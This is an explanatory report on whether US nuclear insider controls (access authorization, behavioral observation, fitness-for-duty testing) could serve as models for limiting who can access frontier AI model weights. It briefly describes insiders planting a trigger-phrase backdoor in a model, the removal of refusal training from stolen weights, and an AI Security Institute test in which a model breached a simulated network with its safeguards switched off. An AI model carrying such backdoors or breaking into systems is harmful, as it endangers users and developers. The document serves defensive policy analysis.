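# Nuclear access authorization and two-person rules as models for controlling access to frontier AI model weights

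## What are model weights, and why do insiders matter?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run and alter the model. Most companies that build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) keep the weights secret, but some of their staff need access to them. Nuclear operators have had a similar problem for decades, because they need people inside the plant, some of whom could do great damage. In the United States, they use access authorization, a formal decision that a person is trustworthy and reliable enough to have access without an escort. They also forbid anyone to handle the most dangerous material alone. Whether governments could ask the same of AI engineers depends first on what a weight file is and who can access it.

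### What a copy is worth

A language model converts text into numbers, combines those numbers with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and converts the result back into text. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over an enormous amount of text to improve the model's predictions. The trained weights are stored in a file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive smaller than a phone.

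Producing the weights is expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and these figures exclude much of the research behind the models. Running a finished model is far cheaper. RAND estimated at the time that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

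A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. These controls run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training, but the thief can remove the refusals with a modest amount of further training.

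The developer also cannot take back a stolen file. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, and police can in principle find and return it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and once the thief has passed on a second copy, seizing the first achieves little. The developer cannot cancel a stolen model as it would a stolen password. The model loses commercial value as newer ones overtake it, but it can still do any harm it could do on the day of the theft.

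### Four kinds of access

People at an AI company come into contact with the weights in different ways, and for security these differences matter more than job titles.

Customers and many employees use the model only through an interface, sending text and getting text back while the weights file stays on the servers. A little information about the model still leaks this way. A rival can train a smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) recounts that researchers have also extracted parts of one OpenAI model just by querying it. But an imitation or a fragment is worth less than the whole file.

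Researchers and engineers also run jobs that use the weights. They write code to train the model further, test it or study its inner workings, and a computing cluster runs that code. The job has to load the weights, but the person who wrote it may never need to see them. How the company configures the cluster determines whether that person could copy them. If jobs can run any code and send data anywhere, anyone allowed to run one can use it to send out a copy of the weights.

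Raw weight access is the ability to read or copy the weight file. The file's size offers some protection, because moving terabytes takes time and somebody may notice, but AI Frontiers calls copying trivial for a person with unthrottled access. RAND thinks most uses do not require raw access and could rely on copy-resistant interfaces instead. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, told AI Frontiers the same about most work in AI laboratories. This is essentially one team's judgment, but if it is right, strict rules would need to cover far fewer people than the whole research staff.

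Administrators run the storage, user accounts, encryption keys and logs. They may never need to open a weight file, but many can give themselves or someone else permission to do so, and some can turn off the logging that would record it. Edward Snowden, who leaked files from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, had worked as a systems administrator. A rule that covered only people who use raw weights in their research would leave out some of the people best placed to take the weights.

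### Insiders, theft and sabotage

An insider is a person with authorized access who uses it, willingly, under pressure or by mistake, to cause harm. The familiar kind is the willing insider, who acts for money, out of conviction or resentment, or to impress a new employer. A coerced insider may have passed every check honestly. A foreign intelligence service can threaten the person's relatives or exploit a debt incurred after hiring. AI Frontiers describes how a capable state might recruit agents at every level of an AI project while its hackers tried to break into the network. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after Snowden, told the same outlet that the agency had to recognize "that trusted insiders could pose real threats".

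Insiders can also leak information by accident. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, asked 20 experts how an attacker might obtain a laboratory's know-how. The experts rated weaknesses in personnel and procedure as highly feasible to exploit for attackers at every level of capability. The study singles out employees who accidentally reveal information in casual conversation or a conference talk. A weight file is safer from this kind of leak, because nobody can recite a trillion numbers, but an engineer can still expose it by putting it in a storage folder with the wrong permissions.

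An insider could also sabotage a model rather than steal it. A person who can change the training data, the code or the weights file might add a hidden behavior, so that the model works normally until a certain phrase appears and then, for instance, writes software with a security hole in it. The company would then ship the altered version to its customers. Unlike theft, sabotage can be reversed if someone discovers it and an older clean copy exists. Limits on how much data can leave a building do not prevent sabotage, because the insider doesn't need to take anything out. Having a second person review every change would help. RAND's 2024 study deliberately covers only theft and copying, so its recommendations do not settle how to prevent sabotage. Nuclear security has always had to deal with both theft of material and damage to the plant.

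### The public record

Few cases are public, and those that are mostly concern something other than weights.

Model weights have leaked irretrievably at least once, and RAND thinks a second incident arguably counts as well. The models were Meta's LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral, both among the strongest of their day. Meta was giving the LLaMA weights to researchers who applied for them, and in March 2023 the file appeared on the open internet. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a model circulating online was his company's and said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both leaks came through people who were allowed to have the file, which makes them insiders in the sense used here, although they did not work for the developers.

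The best-documented case against an employee concerns designs taken by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During the same period, he was discussing a post as chief technology officer at one Chinese company and founding another.

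Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the trial judge threw out the espionage counts on August 20 because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties.

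On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The maximum was ten years for each trade-secret count. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

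Ding joined Google in May 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began taking files three years later, when a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. A background check when he was hired would probably have found nothing, because the events prosecutors describe had not yet happened.

Elon Musk's company xAI alleges a similar sequence in its suit against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, filed on August 28, 2025. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* quotes the complaint's claim that Li had access to components "across the entirety of xAI's technology stack". The company alleges that he uploaded proprietary data to personal storage on July 25, three days before he resigned, and that he meant to take it to OpenAI. He had just sold about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI also claims that he later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal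 lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The reported claims concern confidential data and trade secrets about xAI's model, Grok.

xAI also sued OpenAI itself in a separate case. The judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 because the complaint pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight xAI employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI amended its complaint and lost again, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports.

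Two more cases, both at OpenAI, became public in October 2026. In one, the company alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files containing hardware designs for an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*).

In the other case, OpenAI found a recording device on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on the product team and a Saudi national. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations (US Department of Justice, 2026, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*). OpenAI fired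 him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A court has ordered him held in custody (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*), and his trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). If the accusation is true, he could place the device without access to any computer system that held weights, because he could enter a room unaccompanied, which is the kind of access that nuclear plants control most closely.

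The absence of a public case in which an employee stole frontier weights is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The public record includes only thefts that companies noticed and then chose to report or litigate, and a company that lost its weights would have good reasons to keep quiet. The record does show that engineers at AI companies have taken valuable secrets, and at Google the theft went on for about eleven months.

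The targets in these cases also differ from weights in their value to a thief. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a stolen weight file is a capability the thief can use at once, while stolen know-how is useful only to someone with the computing power and staff to apply it. But know-how can improve one model after another, so it may be worth more in the long run. It also exists in documents, conversations and people's heads, where controls on a file can't protect it.

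### The outside route, and the proposal

Attackers can break in without an insider, and doing so is getting cheaper. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes a test of OpenAI's models on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

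The conditions favored the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An AI company's systems should be harder to breach. Even so, a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April 2026. Personnel rules close one route to the weights, but a developer that vetted every engineer perfectly would still have to defend its network against attacks like these.

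Under the proposal, a license or a law could set conditions on who may access the weights. This would follow the approach of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants. The NRC requires each operator, as a condition of running a plant, to have a program for deciding whom to trust, and it inspects that program rather than choosing the workers itself. A similar condition might require an AI developer to show that everyone who has raw weight access or administers the systems that hold the weights has passed a defined check and remains under some form of observation.

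Companies could do part of this without a law. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards in their highest levels of protection, and warn that some measures at those levels may not be achievable without government help. A standard government background check alone can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers.

The condition's effect would depend largely on whom it covered. If it applied only to a developer's own employees, it would have missed the Mistral leak, which came from a customer's staff, and the leak of the LLaMA weights, which Meta had sent to outside researchers. A condition limited to people who can access weights might not have covered Ding.

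## How does a US nuclear plant decide whom to trust?

The NRC's access authorization rule for nuclear plants, 10 CFR 73.56, covers more people than those who physically enter a plant. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the text in force as of July 2026 under the title *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*.

Each operator must run an access authorization program for everyone who will have unescorted access, meaning permission to be in the plant's protected or vital areas without an authorized companion. The protected area is the fenced, guarded part of the site. Vital areas hold equipment whose failure or destruction could endanger the public. The program also covers guards, the officials who decide on access, and anyone whose duties allow actions "by electronic means, either on site or remotely" that could harm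 the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness. It can therefore cover an administrator who works on plant systems from another state and never enters the plant.

The program must provide "high assurance" that these people are trustworthy and reliable and do not pose an unreasonable risk, including a risk of radiological sabotage (deliberate damage that could expose the public to radiation). Nobody can measure trustworthiness directly, and the rule sets no numerical threshold for it. In practice, an operator complies by carrying out prescribed checks and recording the results.

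### From application to decision

Suppose an operator wants to hire a network engineer to administer a plant's computer systems. It cannot start checking her background until she signs a consent form, which also lets it share what it learns with other operators. She can review the information it collects and correct mistakes. She can withdraw her consent, but this ends her application, and other operators will be able to see that she withdrew. If she lies about her history, for instance by leaving out that another plant once turned her down, the operator may reject her for that alone.

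The operator has to verify the applicant's identity. It checks whether the Social Security number she gave is hers and whether her fingerprint results match the identity she claimed. If she is a foreign national, it also verifies her immigration status.

The employment check covers the past three years. The operator must question every employer from the most recent year, however brief the job, but for the two years before that, it need only question the employer the applicant worked for longest in each calendar month. She must say why she left each job and whether the employer would rehire her, and the operator finds out what she did while unemployed. If she was studying, it checks that she enrolled and that her grades are consistent with taking part. If an employer does not answer within three business days, the operator records this and confirms the job through another source.

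The operator also examines her full credit history. Debt can make a person easier to bribe or coerce, and the same check can expose someone using another person's Social Security number. Applicants who have lived abroad may not have seven years of American credit history, so the operator must try to get financial information from the other country and document its attempts. AI companies recruit worldwide and would often have this problem.

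The people who vouch for her character may not be close relatives or share her home. The FBI supplies her criminal record. The operator's reviewing official, who grants, denies or withdraws unescorted access, must evaluate the entire record, not just the last three years. Section 73.56 names no offense that disqualifies an applicant outright.

She then takes a standardized psychological test designed to detect signs of personality disturbance or mental illness that could affect her reliability. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist sets a threshold for each of the test's scales in advance. Most applicants have a clinical interview only if their scores cross a threshold, but the network engineer has one regardless of her scores because the rule classifies her job as critical to the plant's safe and secure operation. She must also pass drug and alcohol tests under separate fitness-for-duty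 rules.

The reviewing official bases the decision on all this material. The official may grant access only after every required piece of information is in, but may deny it as soon as one disqualifying fact turns up. The operator cannot base a decision on findings more than 30 days old. The rule also requires the screeners, psychologists and personnel database managers involved in vetting to pass checks themselves.

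Operators may rely on one another's checks, so a worker who moves between plants does not have to start again each time. If she left her last plant on good terms within the past 30 days, the new operator only has to repeat the steps on consent, personal history and identity. After more than a year away, she retakes the psychological assessment, and after three years she goes through the whole process again.

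### Keeping access

Much of section 73.56 deals with people who change after they are hired, as Linwei Ding apparently did at Google.

Behavioral observation is a program that trains staff to notice and report conduct suggesting that a colleague has become a risk. Everyone in the access program observes colleagues and is observed by them. Before she gets access, the network engineer must complete the training and pass a comprehensive exam on recognizing dangerous behavior. If she fails, she gets more training and retakes the exam. After that, she must take refresher training or pass the exam again about once a year.

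A worker who has had the training must tell her supervisor, another designated manager or the reviewing official if a colleague's behavior worries her. A manager who receives a report must promptly pass it to the reviewing official, who must reassess the colleague's access. If the official has reason to doubt the colleague, access stops during the investigation. The rule covers any behavior that may adversely affect the plant's safety or security, which leaves a lot to coworkers' judgment. Evidence on how often coworkers report their concerns comes later.

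She must also report any arrest, indictment, criminal charge or conviction of her own, but not parking or speeding tickets. The reviewing official must reconsider her access on the day the report arrives. The operator relies on her honesty, because it may not otherwise learn of an arrest until it next requests her criminal record. Concealing an arrest is itself grounds for losing access.

Most workers are rechecked, including a new credit review, within five years of their last check. People in critical jobs are rechecked within three years, and they also repeat the psychological assessment every five years. Between rechecks, supervisors review each worker annually and interview those they see too rarely to have an informed opinion. If a recheck is late, the operator must withdraw the person's access until it is done.

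The stricter group includes reactor operators, armed guards, security managers, people who search for weapons and explosives, and people who can grant others access. It also includes plant network administrators and the IT staff who secure plant networks. A plant must therefore recheck its network administrators as often as its reactor operators. This is a useful precedent for applying stricter rules to the administrators of systems that hold model weights.

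The FBI check leaves out people who work only remotely. If the operator doesn't expect someone to have unescorted access, the rule calls instead for a criminal history from a state or local court or agency. Whether the government could open FBI records to AI companies is a separate legal question.

### Who needs to be there

Even a fully trusted network engineer may have no reason to enter a room full of emergency pumps. For each vital area, the operator must therefore keep a list of the people who may enter unescorted under normal conditions. The list may include only people who have a continuing need to enter that area for their work. The manager who directs a person's work must approve that person's place on the list, and the operator must update and re-approve the list at least every 31 days.

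A plant can consider someone trustworthy for years, subject to the rechecks, but its finding that they need access to a particular room expires within a month unless somebody renews it. This is probably the easiest part of the nuclear system for an AI developer to copy. A company could keep a list of everyone with raw weight access and have each person's manager reapprove that access every month. This would require no government records or judgments of character, and it would catch permissions that outlast the project they were granted for.

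### When the answer is no

A denial at one plant also restricts a person's access at others. Operators share access records, and an operator that discovers damaging information about a worker must, on the same day, tell the reviewing official at any other plant where that worker has access. Someone denied access at one plant must go through the full initial process at another before entering its protected area, even with an escort, or working on its systems electronically, even under supervision.

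The rule does protect workers from some unfair entries in their records. If an operator suspends a person's access only because its own paperwork is late, it must not report the suspension as a denial. Once the background check comes back clean, the operator must remove anything in the person's records that could link them to the suspension.

A rejected applicant has a right to know the grounds, to submit further information and to have an "impartial and independent internal management review". The review is independent of the original decision but internal to the company, and section 73.56 provides no appeal to the NRC. The applicant cannot have access during the review, so someone who works inside the plant may be kept from her job for weeks even if her appeal succeeds.

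Sharing denials would be more delicate among AI developers than among nuclear plants. AI developers recruit from one another, as xAI's lawsuits over its former staff show, so a shared file of denials would give each company some power over where its former engineers could work next. An internal review by the company that recorded the denial might not reassure those engineers much.

### Where the rule came from

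The NRC issued the first version of section 73.56 in 1991. The rule is as strict as it is today largely because of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Lyman (2026) recounts in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that soon after the attacks, campaigners Paul Leventhal and Dan Hirsch wrote to the NRC's chairman asking for better vetting of nuclear workers, among other things. The chairman replied that the agency was evaluating its requirements.

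According to NRC's *Access Authorization Programs*, the agency first sent plants advisories, then in February 2002 ordered them to adopt some of the measures. A second order, in January 2003, tightened access authorization specifically and took effect immediately. The NRC did not revise section 73.56 until March 2009, and it gave operators until the end of March 2010 to comply. Because every plant needed an NRC license, the agency could impose stricter vetting by order within 16 months of the attacks, while writing it into the regulations took more than seven years.

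### The 2026 proposal

The NRC now wants to loosen parts of this system. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to overhaul its regulations and, on reactor security, to cut unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The NRC published the resulting security proposal in June 2026. In the press release, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026).

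The table compares the current rule with the proposed one. The last column applies to operators that choose to join a government service reporting arrests as they happen.

| Requirement | In force | Proposed | Proposed, with arrest notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of trustworthiness | High assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| Criminal record recheck, most staff | Every 5 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
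| Criminal record recheck, critical jobs | Every 3 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
| Credit recheck | Every 5 years, or 3 for critical jobs | None | None |
| Psychological reassessment, critical jobs | Every 5 years | Every 5 years | Every 5 years |
| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year, only if the supervisor has too little regular contact | Same |
| Re-approval of vital-area list | Every 31 days | Every 31 days | Every 6 months |
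| Audit of the operator's program | Every 24 months | Every 36 months | Every 36 months |
| Audit of off-site contractors' vetting services | Every 12 months | Every 24 months | Every 24 months |

Most of the first check would remain, including the credit history, the psychological test and the FBI record. The observation training, the duty to report colleagues and the internal review of denials would also remain.

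The change from "high" to "reasonable" assurance settles a long-running dispute. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, had argued for years that the NRC was holding plants to a stricter standard than the law required. The institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Bypasses its Own Regulations* objects to NRC staff using "high assurance" to justify new demands on access programs, when the legal standard is reasonable assurance of adequate protection. According to the institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Persists with Higher than Necessary Hurdles*, it argued in a joint letter with the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, that "high assurance" amounted to a zero-risk threshold. Neither phrase is defined by a number, so the new wording would probably matter most in disputes over whether an operator has done enough beyond the listed checks.

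The NRC (2026) explains most of the other changes in its proposed rule by what it has learned since 2009. It argues that a credit check is important when a person first applies but that repeating it adds little, because criminal record updates and observation by colleagues detect problems more effectively. It gives no figures with this argument. The credit recheck is also the only step after hiring that looks directly at a worker's finances, and a worker under pressure over a debt may have no criminal record and may behave normally at work. The NRC's reasoning on the yearly review is easier to accept, because a supervisor who sees someone every day learns little from an annual form. The agency gives no separate reason for rechecking people in critical jobs, including network administrators, every five years instead of three.

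The FBI's Rap Back service keeps a person's fingerprints on file and alerts the subscriber to new criminal activity, so an operator would learn of an arrest soon after it happened, even if the worker hid it. With these alerts, a ten-year interval between full checks may be safer than a five-year interval without them. It is less clear why joining the service should also let an operator review its vital-area list twice a year instead of monthly, since the list records who still needs to enter and the service does not track job changes. The service also would not have helped with someone like Ding, who had not been arrested when he was copying files.

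The notice also proposes changing when vetting has to start. Operators must now have the full program running before nuclear fuel arrives on site. The change would let them wait until just before they first load fuel into the reactor, as the NRC allowed at two new units of the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2021. The agency reasons that fresh fuel is no more dangerous in storage at the plant than it was on the truck. An AI developer would similarly have to decide when, during a training run, unfinished weights become worth guarding.

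Operators would audit their programs less often, and the NRC relies partly on its own inspectors to monitor those programs. But Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), reports that the agency has cut resources for routine physical and cyber security inspections, in some cases by more than half. It has also closed the security office it set up after 2001. If he is right, operator audits and NRC inspections would both become weaker checks on the quality of vetting at the same time.

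### A lighter program for some plants

The NRC has a second, less demanding access rule, section 73.120. It applies only to plants that can show sabotage would not cause a large release of radiation and that are licensed under Part 53, a set of rules for new reactor types that the agency finished in March 2026. According to NRC guidance, the program is modeled on those for research reactors and for holders of radioactive materials.

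Under eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, applicants still go through a background investigation, including a credit check and an FBI record check, but take no psychological assessment. The rule also still covers people who could affect the plant remotely. Workers must report worrying behavior they observe in person or by video, but they need no formal training or exam. The reviewing official reviews each person's access every year, and the operator repeats the FBI check every ten years.

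The 2026 proposal would open this program to plants with other kinds of license. To qualify, an operator would have to show that an attacker could not achieve any "target set", a combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would lead to a release above a specified dose. It could not rely on guards, alarms or quick action by staff to show this. Today's large reactors would probably struggle to meet the test. The NRC suggests that qualifying operators could replace a training course with brief staff guidance modeled on the government's "If you see something, say something" campaign.

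The principle is that vetting should depend on the worst harm an insider could do. Applied to AI, it would mean light rules for weak models and strict rules for the most dangerous ones, but this would require a way to measure the danger. Nuclear engineers can calculate the radiation dose at the plant boundary, but AI developers have no comparable unit for the harm a stolen model could do.

The threshold is disputed even in the nuclear case. UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the new sabotage standard would tolerate attacks that cause a larger radioactive release than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Neither this statement, which concerns guards and attackers, nor Lyman's later essay discusses the changes to vetting. But the proposed dose limits would also determine which plants could use the lighter access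 program, so the objection is relevant to vetting too.

### Where the proposal stands

The NRC took comments until July 27, 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, supported the framework. McGuire, introducing the group's comment, calls the framework flexible and responsible and mentions only one recommendation. In a separate statement on the whole batch of new rules, the group also asked the NRC to publish what its staff sends to the commissioners and how the commissioners vote, and to check that the rules work together.

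Two of the NRC's questions to the public could change the outcome. One was whether to revise or drop the term "vital areas" for power reactors, which might leave the monthly list without a defined place to apply to. The other was whether new operators should get the relaxations, since the case for many of the relaxations rests on the record of plants that have run for decades. Like new operators, AI developers have no such record.

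The agency estimates that the entire security package, of which access authorization is a small part, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. Almost all of the savings would go to the industry.

The proposal has not yet replaced the 2009 system. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave November 23, 2026 as the target for a final rule. By September the target had moved to January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the agency's own schedule. In late October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different measure, on reactor designs the government has already tested, as the first major change to reactor regulations to become final under the executive order. If the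 NRC publishes the security rule in January and keeps its proposed timetable, the rule will take effect 30 days later, and operators will have until about mid-July 2027 to comply.

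## What do fitness-for-duty programs test, and what do they find?

A background check does little to predict whether a nuclear worker will be impaired on a given shift. Fitness-for-duty rules aim to prevent impairment from drugs, alcohol, fatigue or illness. The NRC first issued them in 1989, after it had begun to focus on the role people play in plant safety, according to NRC's *Fitness for Duty*.

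The NRC's current rules, *Part 26—Fitness for Duty Programs*, serve security as well as safety. Under them, avoiding substance abuse counts as evidence that a person is trustworthy. *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* (Chirayath, 2024) describes the same two aims in reliability programs generally: countering insider threats and ensuring that people with access to critical assets and information are physically and mentally fit. An AI developer guarding weights would care mostly about insider threats.

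### Who the rules cover

Part 26 applies to everyone with unescorted access to a reactor's protected area, whatever their job. It also covers people who must report to the plant's emergency centers, and the program's own staff, such as those who collect specimens or choose whom to test. The access authorization rule has a category for people who can affect a plant only remotely, but Part 26 does not. An administrator who works on plant systems from another state therefore needs a background check, but Part 26 does not by itself require them to take a drug test.

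The rules also apply to companies that hold large enough quantities of material usable in a nuclear bomb. At these companies, they cover people who handle, measure, move or guard the most easily stolen material, and anyone who writes or can see the procedures and records for safeguarding it. So the NRC already requires drug tests of some people because of the information they can access.

### How testing works

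Operators must test workers on five kinds of occasion:

- before granting access, usually within the preceding 30 days
- at random
- for cause, when a worker's behavior or credible information suggests substance abuse
- after an event such as a serious injury or a radiation release to which the worker's error may have contributed
- as follow-up, to check that someone with a past problem is staying off drugs or alcohol

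Each year, the operator must carry out at least half as many random tests as it has workers. It draws names at least weekly, and tests on weekends and night shifts too. A worker who has just been tested goes straight back into the pool, so some people are tested twice in a year, while the chance of not being selected all year is about e^(−0.5), or 61%.

The laboratory tests a specimen, usually urine, for marijuana, cocaine, opioids, amphetamines and PCP. If the first test is positive, the laboratory runs a second, more specific one. A physician called the medical review officer then considers whether the worker has a legitimate explanation, such as a prescription, before declaring a violation. The worker can ask a second laboratory to retest the specimen.

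Alcohol testing uses breath or saliva. Workers may not drink in the five hours before a shift. A blood alcohol level of 0.04% is always a violation, and the threshold falls to 0.03% after an hour at work and 0.02% after two because the body clears alcohol over time.

A worker with a first confirmed positive test loses access for at least 14 days. In August 2025, for example, a licensed employee at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee lost access for 14 days after testing positive for alcohol (NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 29, 2025* (2025)). To return, a worker must have a treatment plan and be found fit by a substance abuse expert, and must then pass at least 15 unannounced tests over three years. A worker who tests positive a second time, or who uses drugs or drinks alcohol inside the plant, loses access for at least five years. Anyone who cheats on a test or refuses to take one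 loses access permanently.

Workers can also seek help before they fail a test. Operators must offer employees confidential counseling and referral to treatment, and cannot require counselors to routinely report who comes forward. Counselors must still tell the program's managers if someone poses an immediate hazard.

Limits on working hours apply only to reactor operators, armed guards, those who maintain important equipment, and some fire and radiation staff. These workers may work at most 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days, unless the company running the plant grants a waiver. A plant engineer with unescorted access but none of these duties has no such limit. Neither do the people who guard or keep records on bomb-usable material, because Part 26 exempts their employers from its fatigue rules.

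### What the tests find

Operators report their results to the NRC every year. The table gives figures from the NRC's *Fitness for Duty Program Performance and Trends and Regulatory Updates* (2022), where the 2021 results are still in draft. Violations include positive tests, refusals and tampered specimens.

| Year | People tested | Violations | Random violation rate, employees | Random violation rate, contractors | Attempts to cheat |
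|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 148,741 | 1,176 | 0.14% | 0.90% | 305 |
| 2018 | 145,797 | 1,187 | 0.17% | 0.68% | 298 |
| 2019 | 131,417 | 1,085 | 0.19% | 0.86% | 307 |
| 2020 | 124,678 | 1,047 | 0.23% | 0.92% | 288 |
| 2021 | 114,208 | 1,100 | 0.28% | 1.15% | 273 |

Across all types of test in 2021, 0.38% of operators' own employees and 1.26% of contractors had a violation. The overall rate of 0.96% was almost the same as the 0.97% that an NRC notice reported for 1997, although the list of drugs and the thresholds have changed since then. But in random testing, the rate among employees doubled between 2017 and 2021.

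In 2021, two thirds of violations were found before the person had access. Random tests found another 274. For-cause tests were positive far more often, at 15%, but operators ordered only 260 of them, which found 39 violations. Random testing therefore catches many people whom nobody had reported.

Cheating is common among those who fail. Typically they bring in synthetic urine or someone else's, which they can do because people usually give the specimen in private. The NRC now puts cheating at 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year, and its slides show 30 to 35 percent for 2016 to 2021. These figures include only the attempts that testers noticed. Contractors made at least 94 percent of those attempts, and about three quarters happened at the pre-access test. Over those six years the NRC counted 1,776 attempts, of which general maintenance workers made 1,296, engineers ten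 and licensed reactor operators none. A reactor operator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York did later refuse a random test, and the NRC cited him for it in April 2024.

Nuclear plants reported 1,174 violations and 293 people caught cheating for 2025, according to *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026), which draws on an NRC slide presentation. Moltzen calls the cheating figure a record, but the NRC's earlier slides show higher numbers for 2016 through 2019.

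Laboratories also make mistakes. Operators must secretly include prepared samples among the real ones they send for testing, and the NRC reports that these checks find unsatisfactory work every year, including failures to detect drugs that were present.

### The Watts Bar case

On July 17, 2025, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) selected a reactor operator at its Watts Bar plant for a random drug test during a training week. He returned to licensed duties two days later and continued until the result arrived on July 28. It showed 248 nanograms of cocaine metabolites per milliliter, against a cutoff of 150. Another test, which he took in September to regain access, showed 197. TVA then asked the NRC to terminate his license.

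These details come from the NRC's *Notice of Violation, EAI-RII-2026-0002* (2026). The man told the agency in March 2026 that he did not know why he had tested positive and that the cause was probably environmental. The NRC rejected this explanation because it sets the cutoffs high enough to rule out incidental exposure.

The man held one of the most closely watched jobs at the plant, and random testing caught him without requiring anyone to suspect him. But he worked for up to nine days while the laboratory and reviewers handled his specimen. If he had been tested for cause, he would have had to stay off duty until a negative result came back.

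According to the notice, he worked "under the influence of cocaine", which the regulation defines as testing above the cutoff. Metabolites show that a person has used a drug, but not how impaired he was on a particular shift. The notice doesn't describe any mistake at the controls.

### The proposal to test less

The security package that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would also change Part 26. Like the proposed changes to access authorization, these are not yet in force.

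The most disputed change would cut the random testing rate from 50 to 25 percent for most of the operators' own employees. The rate would stay at 50 percent for contractors, licensed reactor operators, security personnel, fitness-for-duty staff, and supervisors who direct safety or security work. Moltzen reports that the change would eliminate about 12,600 tests a year. The chance that an affected employee goes three years without a random test would rise from about 22 to 47 percent.

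The NRC bases the cut in testing on about 35 years of results. Contractors tested positive two to three times as often as employees, and employees rarely cheated on the tests. New York State objected that the agency had "not provided a substantive analysis" and should study the effects before halving the tests. Moltzen also reports criticism from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, a union.

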